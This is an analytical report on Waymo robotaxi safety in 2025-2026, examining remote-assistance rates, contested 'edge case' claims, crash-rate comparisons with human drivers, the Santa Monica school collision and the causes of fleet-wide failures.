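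In Hubbard's California data, the trend in remote assistance stops depends on whether they are counted per mile or per ride. The rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in the second and third quarters of 2026. But the cars drove many more empty miles in the third quarter, so stops per 100 rides rose by a fifth, from about 3.3 to 4.0. The remote staff's workload grew by about 18 percent, in line with the miles driven, while the number of rides fell.

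### Waymo's claim about edge cases

Karp told the Times that the rate of edge cases was falling, but did not give a figure, define an edge case, specify a period, or say whether the rate was per mile, per trip or per car. Waymo does not appear to have published any of these details since.

Waymo tracks such failure rates, and at least one of them rose in the fall of 2025. In its report to NHTSA on the school bus recall, the company wrote that its engineers had found the defect while analyzing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out.

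The term "edge case" makes the claim hard to test. If it covers only situations the cars weren't trained to handle, a stopped school bus is no longer an edge case once Waymo has trained the software on it, even if some cars still drive past. The rate of edge cases could then fall while the rate of failures stayed the same. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who studies driverless cars and the policies that govern them, also objected to the label, telling the Times that some of these situations are edge cases for driverless cars but not for transportation, since big crowds are normal in a large city.

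If Koopman is right that Waymo's cars often don't detect when they are in trouble, a count of failures based on the cars' requests for help will miss some of the worst ones. Waymo would also have to include reports from police, passengers and other drivers, and have staff check a sample of ordinary trips.

Even an accurate average failure rate could mislead, because expansion changes where the cars drive. Suppose the cars fail 10 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. With a million miles in each, the average is 6 per million. If Waymo adds 3 million suburban miles, the average falls to 3.6, although the cars are no better in either place. The mix of miles may be shifting in a similar way in California, where miles with no ride assigned rose 50 percent in one quarter.

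To check the claim, outsiders would need Waymo to define in advance which failures it will count and report every known case each quarter, including those in which nobody was hurt. They would also need to know how often the cars encountered each situation, such as a loading school bus or a closed lane, broken down by city and software release. An independent auditor would need to confirm that Waymo had not left out difficult cases. Some of this data might be commercially sensitive, but Waymo could publish rates without revealing how the software works.

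The available evidence partly supports the claim. School bus citations fell sharply, and entries into closed freeway lanes did too, though this is less certain. Hubbard also reports that collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, even though mileage rose. But remote assistance stops per mile did not fall over the same two quarters. Those stops include many routine questions, so they are an imperfect measure of edge cases, but they are the broadest public measure of how often the software needs help.

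In response, Trujillo told the Times that Waymo has 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even if correct, that figure does not measure how often the cars block a street or enter a closed lane, because most of those failures cause no crash.

### What public records leave out

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports covered the problems behind Waymo's first three recalls well, because all 19 events that led to them were collisions. Of the 39 events behind the next five recalls, Waymo described only one as a collision. A researcher who relied on crash reports would miss almost everything that led to a recall after December 2025, and might conclude that Waymo's problems had nearly disappeared.

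The CPUC's quarterly data is broader, covering miles, trips, collisions, remote assistance stops and complaints, which rose in the third quarter. But it is limited to California, and the current format goes back only seven quarters, to the start of 2025. The public version also leaves out trip counts by neighborhood, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the Presidio or the Marina. The third-quarter figures became available in late November, nearly five months after the fireworks.

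The power cut produced 1,593 cases by the CPUC's definition, but would have produced about 63 by the narrower one in the California DMV's new reports on "immobilizations". The smaller number measures the work of recovering cars, and the larger one comes closer to measuring the disruption to traffic. A comparison between years is valid only if it uses the same definition for both.

Cities have records that no state or federal database contains, such as emergency calls and video from school buses. Dispatchers' calls showed how much the December stoppages had affected San Francisco's emergency crews. But these records depend heavily on who is watching, as Austin's bus cameras showed. People may also report more incidents after a failure makes the news. Without mileage for each city, a rise in complaints could mean worse driving, more cars or just more attention.

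### Many cars stopping at once

If each of 800 cars in a city gets stuck once a year, independently of the others, the city has about two stuck cars a day, usually in different places. If a blackout instead stops all of them on the same evening, the yearly rate per car is the same, but the city has 800 stopped cars at once.

A quarterly average would barely show the evening of the power cut, which was the worst for traffic. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2025. Spread over that many miles, the 1,593 stops in the power cut come to about 94 per million miles, or 2 percent of the rate of remote assistance stops a year later.

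The harm from a shared failure can also grow faster than the fleet. Suppose recovery crews can clear 20 cars an hour. If 60 cars need help at once, the crews take three hours and the average car blocks the road for an hour and a half, for a total of 90 hours of obstruction. If 120 cars need help, the same crews take six hours, the average doubles to three hours, and the total rises to 360. Doubling the number of cars therefore quadruples the obstruction, and five times as many cars would cause 25 times as much.

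If N cars stop together and crews clear r of them an hour, the cars spend a total of N²/(2r) hours stopped. Waymo can keep this total in proportion to its fleet by adding crews as it adds cars. Even then, having more stopped cars on the same streets may block the tow trucks, as happened at the fireworks.

Cars can also fail together because they run the same software on the same streets. This happened on a small scale in the crashes that led to Waymo's first recall. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA. Although Waymo called this arrangement exceptionally rare, a second collision was no longer unlikely once the truck was on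 a road that Waymo's cars were using, because the next car would make the same prediction.

The five cars that entered closures in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and the seven in the Bay Area on May 18 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. When more cars use a road, more of them can repeat a mistake before Waymo notices and stops them. If Waymo takes an hour to respond and a car passes the closure every 20 minutes, about three cars are at risk. With five times as many cars, about 15 are at risk unless Waymo responds faster.

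Where Waymo adds cars therefore matters as well as how many it adds. Adding cars in San Francisco increases the number that can get stuck in a blackout there, but adding them in Denver does not. Software defects can spread much more widely. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet within about a month and carried the school bus defect to 3,067 cars.

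## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Trujillo's figure of 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes comes from a comparison with human drivers that Waymo updates about every three months. Waymo (2026) published that figure on June 24, using data through March. In September, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported the next update, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June and shows a 95 percent reduction. Both updates show 82 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury.

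### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts any crash in which something or someone made contact with the Waymo, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent confidence interval |
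|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

Waymo publishes the percentage and the difference for the first three rows, and the two counts are calculated from those. Its page shows confidence intervals as bars on a graph. The intervals in the table are estimates from the counts. They understate the real uncertainty because they treat the human benchmark as exact.

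The 95 percent figure is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo had also counted three in the March data, against about 50 expected. The reduction rose from 94 to 95 percent because the cars drove another 51 million miles without adding to the count. A fourth serious crash would have lowered it to 93 percent.

Two crashes since June could raise the count. On July 26 in Los Angeles, a car struck and seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this one may count even though the Waymo did not touch the pedestrian. In September, an SUV driving against traffic hit another Waymo in the city, and its driver went to the hospital with alleged serious injuries (The Machine Record's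 *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*).

The injury figure is much more reliable because it is based on 183 crashes. It also shows no sign that the cars crashed more often as the fleet grew. From April to June 2026, Waymo recorded about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. The quarter is too short to prove an improvement, and late reports may change the count.

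### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

It then counts vehicles in crashes, because counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles, the same record as a Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting vehicles nearly doubles the human rate.

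The next step adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20 percent of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70 percent of its miles downtown, people with that same mix would average 4.8, so Waymo uses 4.8 as the human rate for comparison.

Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 injury crashes in police records represent about 100 actual ones. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many are missing. This probably makes Waymo look a little worse in those two comparisons than it should.

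Waymo had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. That is 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent.

A "serious" injury is one that a police report marks as incapacitating or fatal. When Waymo's own crash reports to NHTSA allege a serious injury or death, the company requests the police report and counts the crash if the police agree. Until it obtains the police report, it lists the case as unknown. This procedure can remove crashes from the count but cannot add one that Waymo had reported as less severe. The total is only three, and three more would lower the reduction to 90 percent.

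The results differ widely between cities.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rates are similar everywhere, so most of the variation comes from the human benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the expected injury crashes, so its benchmark affects the overall comparison the most.

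### The journal studies

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The first comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. It found significant reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

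The current data show a similar pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected. It had 88 rear-end crashes, against 169 expected, and these made up almost half of its total. A robotaxi can avoid running red lights, but it has less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

A second line of research uses insurance claims, which do not depend on a police report. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they come closer to measuring how well the cars drive. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study 25.3 million miles of its cars' driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than for human drivers overall.

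### The study that found 68 percent fewer crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. The institute paid for the study, and the researchers have submitted it to a journal.

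The main problem for Teoh and colleagues was that companies must report tiny bumps that an ordinary driver would ignore. Waymo deals with this by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. The researchers instead read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they discussed any case where this didn't happen.

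They began with 1,692 reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or involved a car under manual control left 736. They judged that 159 of these were, or might have been, worth reporting to the police, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so its rate was 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, again excluding freeways. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

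The comparison depends heavily on which crashes count, because the authors excluded 308 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos. That left 64 reportable crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. To erase Waymo's advantage, the authors would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308, which is hard to believe. Police involvement offers a rough check on the exclusions. Across all companies, police were involved in 16 percent of the excluded crashes. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44 percent below the human rate.

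The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues found a 35 percent reduction in all police-reportable crashes. Part of the gap comes from the type of crash, since their figures for injury crashes in the area give a reduction of about 76 percent. Most of the rest comes from the human benchmark. Theirs covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, and is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's adjusted benchmark is more than five times as high.

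The suburbs are a poor match for the dense streets where Waymo mostly drove, so the IIHS benchmark is probably too low. But the size of the gap shows how much Waymo's result for the city depends on its adjustment for location. A harsh test drops both of Waymo's adjustments and applies the overall human injury rate from the IIHS study, 1.49 per million miles, to all 271.3 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would be 55 percent fewer. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the choice of benchmark probably did not create it.

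The IIHS study covers driving only through the end of 2024, before most of Waymo's growth and all of its 2025 and 2026 failures. In its Austin data, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little driving to judge.

### Who wrote the research and the reports

Most of the published research comes from Waymo or its partners, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo responds that anyone can repeat the calculation. Federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes the case numbers, miles and benchmark on its data page for download.

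The IIHS study answers much of this objection, but Teoh and Kidd still relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish and on crash accounts that Waymo wrote, some of them partly redacted. They had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Companies can also leave things out of their reports. Waymo's former rival Cruise failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order. There is no evidence that Waymo has hidden an injury crash, and the trust Cruise lost gives Waymo a strong reason not to.

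Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into the Waymo from another direction. Four had mixed or unclear fault, and in two the Waymo was not hit. These accounts also come from Waymo, and a car that brakes for no good reason can cause a rear-end crash. Still, a fleet that often drove into people or cars would be unlikely to have this crash record.

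### Which human driver

The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the human standard is too low. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, writing that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi safe.

Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that if a robotaxi replaces a trip by an average driver, the average is the right comparison for public health. It also says that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair description of the data, but it leaves open how Waymo compares with the careful driver Koopman proposed as the standard for school buses.

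The insurance study offers a partial answer because it also used a tougher benchmark, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Compared with those drivers, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average car. Careful drivers would have to beat the average by about 82 percent, on Waymo's figures, to match its injury rate. Some probably do, but the public data cannot show how many.

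Waymo competes with professional drivers, so they would be another natural comparison. Waymo says no public source reports both crashes and miles driven for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. But Chen and Shladover compared Waymo with Uber drivers within San Francisco in 2024, so a comparison is possible where a company shares its data.

### Freeways and empty cars

The percentages do not cover freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to publish one later. The freeway pauses of 2026 will have delayed the comparison. The gap matters because the California DMV considered Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, and the company's main safety figure is not evidence for or against that view. Analysts also noted in Quartz (2026) that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

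Some of the reduction in injury crashes could also come from cars driving empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's reportable crashes had nobody inside, and 81 percent of these were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55 percent of the occupied cars. Waymo responds that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain little of the reduction.

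But empty miles also add traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles were empty, so it drove about 1.9 miles there for every mile with a rider. If that ratio held everywhere, Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a rider would be about 66 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. The 66 percent figure is better for a rider who would otherwise have driven, but it understates Waymo's advantage for one who would have taken an Uber, because Uber drivers also travel empty between passengers.

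### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for one. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would give a lower figure of three or four deaths. That rate includes freeways and counts a collision between two cars once instead of twice, so six is the better estimate for fatal crashes involving a Waymo.

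The IIHS study found no fatal crash involving any driverless car up to the end of 2024, but there has been at least one since. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in the hospital. Waymo counts three serious crashes, a category that includes deaths, so between one and three should be fatal, unless another fatal crash is still waiting for a police report.

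If Waymo's true fatal crash rate matched the human rate, the chance of seeing at most one fatal crash would be about 2 percent. The chance would be 6 percent for at most two and 15 percent for at most three. Researchers usually require less than 5 percent, so the evidence leans in Waymo's favor but depends on one or two crashes. At about 6 million miles a week, another year of driving would raise the number of fatal crashes expected at the human rate to about 13, enough to detect a large difference.

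For now, Waymo cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The results are plausible, since many fatal crashes involve speeding or alcohol, but a simulation can include only the failures its designers thought of.

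### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, past five cars waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV, which hid her from the Waymo.

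The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called 911.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the faster impact could easily have injured her more seriously.

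Waymo's model human driver, however, starts from the same position and speed as the Waymo and differs only in how quickly and how well it reacts. The comparison therefore measures the quality of the emergency braking, not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of waiting cars outside a school at drop-off time.

The starting speed mattered because braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a Waymo that began braking at the same spot from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The model human brakes later, so the reduction is only 17² − 14², or 93. That driver would have had to be going about 11 mph to hit her at 6 mph.

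This calculation assumes constant braking and that the girl is in the same place. It also ignores that a slower driver covers less ground before braking, so the human threshold is probably a little above 11 mph. By this estimate, an attentive person driving at the Waymo's speed would have done worse, but the Waymo could probably have avoided her by driving 2 mph slower.

The car was well below the street's 25 mph limit, but the collision happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, which the car must have left roughly two seconds earlier. William Riggs, who studies driverless cars at the University of San Francisco, stressed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos, unlike many people, obey speed limits in school zones. Understanding AI, which is generally favorable to Waymo, said it was unclear whether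 the car should have been more cautious.

A careful driver would have had reasons to slow down, including the time of day, the school, the line of cars and the poor view between them. The Waymo had also just dropped off a passenger there. It drove better than many people would have, but probably not cautiously enough.

On January 28, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The agency mentioned a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and said it would examine whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools. It later asked how often each car had driven through a school zone and how the software detects groups of children. The public version of Waymo's reply includes the questions but leaves the answers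 blank.

The NTSB opened its own investigation and has not determined a probable cause. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

This collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, compared with 93 expected for average drivers. That ratio is good evidence that pedestrians are safer around Waymos than around average drivers. But seven crashes are too few to reveal a weakness in one setting, such as driving too fast near schools.

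### What crash rates leave out

Some crashes that a Waymo helps cause do not count against it. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not cleared for freeways onto Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but more than two minutes later an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI.

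Waymo's rules would exclude this crash from the comparison even if it had happened on an ordinary street, because nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is consistent with police records, which also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, but it favors a fleet whose typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place.

Crash rates exclude blocked roads, delayed ambulances and illegally passed school buses unless there is a collision. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates said the company's data was incomplete. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, made a similar point after the IIHS study, citing the robotaxi gridlock in San Francisco (Webull).

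The comparison omits some harms, but they would have to be large to cancel the benefit. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. To outweigh that, delays to ambulances and fire engines would have to have led to dozens of deaths or serious injuries, and no public record links even one to a delay caused by a Waymo. However, nobody has systematically looked for such cases, and a single blocked street during a major fire or earthquake could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

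Near misses are even harder to count. Federal rules require reports of crashes, so a car that passes close to a road worker or a child without touching anyone creates no record outside the company. Waymo released videos with its September figures that show its cars avoiding collisions, including one with a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked car. The company does not appear to have published how often other people had to brake, swerve or jump aside to avoid a Waymo.

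## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Few of Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 involved a crash, so crash rates leave out most of them. The table compares the failures by what the cars sensed, what went wrong next and how Waymo responded. The third column is partly inference for the incidents involving the fireworks and the officer, because Waymo has not fully explained them.

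| Case | Did the car sense the hazard? | What went wrong | Cars affected at once | Main fix | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Usually, though perhaps not in some Austin videos | Ranked clearing the way above waiting; once, a remote agent gave a wrong answer | One | New software | Partly: violations continued, but Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| San Francisco power cut | Yes | Waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go | Hundreds | Blackout warning for the cars, alert for surges in requests | No similar test yet |
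| Floodwater | Yes in San Antonio, perhaps not in Atlanta | Slowed down but did not stop | One to several | Tighter operating limits | No: cars got stuck again in May and November |
| Closed freeway lanes | Sometimes | Missed the closure, or ranked other hazards above it | Up to seven in a day | New software and better planning, then no freeways | No: cars entered closed lanes again from October |
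| Fourth of July fireworks | The crowd, probably; the lit fireworks, unclear | Waited for a gap in the crowd; drove over fireworks | Dozens | Exclusion zone at the next big event | Yes, but it did not test the cars in a crowd |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, until something blocked the view | Moved off while the order still applied | One | New software | Too early to tell |

In at least four of the six cases, a car detected something important and then responded badly, so better sensors alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

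Many of the cars' bad responses would have been sensible in ordinary traffic but were wrong for the circumstances. A driver should normally get out of a bus's way, slow down when unsure what is ahead, move away from a merging truck and wait for people to clear the road. It is also prudent to ask for confirmation about a dark traffic light.

In four of the cases, cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed where they were, but in the power cut and for most of the evening of the fireworks, they stood still when they should have moved. Waymo can't solve the whole problem by making its cars more cautious, because cars that stop more readily for possible hazards will also block more streets.

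### Koopman's explanation

Koopman offers one explanation for all of these failures. In the August article that The Star reprinted, he said the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. A car also doesn't request help if it hasn't detected that it is in trouble.

Koopman explains in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that machine learning extracts statistical patterns from training data, so it works best in situations that resemble that data. A car trained on dry and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as either. A flooded or frozen road may be so unlike the training data that the software has no basis for a response.

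Some gaps involve only familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. The training data will include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but that doesn't guarantee the software can tell these two scenes apart.

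The usual answer is to collect more data. Koopman argues that this can't cover every case, because the world has a "heavy tail" of events that are each very rare but together are common. Tech Brew (2026) quotes a similar argument comparing the approach to trying to collect every creature in Pokémon.

An example with invented numbers shows why the shape of the tail matters. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens on average once every 100 million miles. A fleet driving 6 million miles a week will meet about 600 of these events a week. After 300 million miles, it will have seen about 95 percent of the kinds, and only about 30 events a week will be of a kind it hasn't seen before.

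Suppose instead that there are a million kinds of event, each happening once every 10 billion miles. The fleet still meets 600 events a week, but after 300 million miles it has encountered only 3 percent of the kinds, so about 580 of those events are new. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, and a company can't find out only by counting the situations it has already fixed.

People meet new situations too. Koopman thinks they usually cope because they sense that something is wrong and reduce the risk while they work out what to do. Robotaxi companies borrow that ability from remote staff, and Koopman lists four things that must go right:

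- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The remote worker has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request.
- The worker needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
- The company has to keep the worker's own mistakes rare, because the car often has no way to catch them.

Koopman writes that every driverless car incident in the news is a failure of one of these four.

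### Testing the explanation against the filings

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, and says that any mistake by the car is an edge case by definition unless the equipment is defective. This is a useful way for engineers to think, but it can't be tested because it would fit any failure. His narrower claim, that the cars don't recognize trouble and so don't ask for help, can be checked against what Waymo reported.

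Koopman's explanation only partly fits the flood in San Antonio. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car had detected the water and slowed down, so it had not mistaken the road for dry. Koopman says people first reduce the risk and buy time. The car did this by slowing down, but it did not use the time to stop. The report doesn't mention a request for help. The Atlanta passenger's account of a car entering water at normal speed fits Koopman's explanation better.

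Koopman's account fits the school bus defect less well. A stopped school bus is not a novel situation, and the cars had begun to respond correctly. The software was overconfident in the sense that it acted on a wrong prediction. But the error came from a change to software that, as Waymo told NHTSA, had not shown this behavior before, and the gaps in the data that Koopman describes do little to explain why the change caused it.

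In the closed freeway lanes, Koopman's explanation applies to any cars that failed to recognize the construction zone, but not to any that recognized it and gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Without a count for each cause, we can't tell how much of the problem his explanation covers.

The power cut contradicts the narrow claim, because the cars recognized that they were unsure and asked for help so often that the remote staff could not keep up. It does fit Koopman's third condition, since the staff did not have enough time. Koopman also names power cuts as a reason for companies to plan for surges in requests.

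His four conditions match the record better than his short explanation does. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, the car sent the right query about a school bus, but the remote agent answered it wrongly. At the fireworks, the remote staff could do nothing for a car with a flat battery. When an object hides a police officer, an agent who sees only the live video may not know that the officer has just given an order.

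Several of the conditions failed together during Elliot Slade's freeway ride. Slade told the Times that he pressed the car's support button and that nobody answered until the car had left the highway. He had noticed the danger, but he had no control over the car and could not reach anyone who might have helped.

Most of Waymo's remedies changed the software or restricted where the cars drive, and the main remedy for the power cut reduced the cars' reliance on remote staff. Those staff also can't steer the cars. These facts don't support Koopman's other claim to the Times, that Waymo has responded by handing control to a remote human operator instead of solving the underlying problems. Koopman has a stronger argument that the service can't currently operate without such staff, which makes them essential to its safety.

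### The dispute over "edge cases"

Whether these failures count as edge cases depends partly on whose experience is the standard. Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, and Morrison, the head of NHTSA, treat big crowds and emergency scenes as ordinary, and Raifman told the Times that Waymo's failures were foreseeable.

Franklin Trujillo of Waymo told the Times that the company wants its cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before." But Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

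These positions conflict less than they seem to. Under Koopman's definition, a situation that is ordinary for people can still be an edge case for the car if the training data did not cover it well enough. Raifman and Morrison are really asking a separate question, which is whether the company should have dealt with the situation beforehand.

The critics have the better case that these events were foreseeable. Every state has a law about stopped school buses. Waymo's cars had been through smaller power cuts, and its service area included places with heavy rain. The freeway ramp closures in Phoenix were planned in advance, the date of the fireworks was public, and police have long directed traffic by hand. The hardest event to foresee was probably a man lighting a firework in front of a car, but even that was much more likely on July 4 than on most other nights.

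Waymo also had public warnings. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, listed flooded roads and stopped school buses among the industry's problems when he put Waymo's fleet at about 1,000 cars. He also mentioned a Waymo that a police officer had to move away from a grass fire in the Bay Area, probably the car stranded near Redwood City in August 2025. Koopman points out that UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020.

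Foreseeing a situation is easier than programming a car to handle it, and a company that waited to solve every foreseeable problem would never start. It could still keep its cars away from a known hazard until they could handle it. The label also becomes a weaker defense each time the same failure happens. When a car entered a closed freeway lane in October 2026, Waymo had known about the problem for six months.

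### How growth contributed

Growth played a different part in each case, and in one it was not the cause at all.

The school bus defect came from a software release that went to the existing fleet, so a company that had stopped expanding could have made the same mistake. But growth had put more cars on the road with that software, which increased the number of violations. With 700 cars instead of 3,067, the same defect might have led to about three citations instead of 12, and Waymo might have taken longer to notice it.

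The number of cars in one place was central to the failure during the power cut. A check that had worked for a small fleet became a bottleneck with 829 cars in the affected area. Density mattered at the fireworks too, because each stalled car could trap the ones behind it, but the size of the crowd and the city's planning were also to blame.

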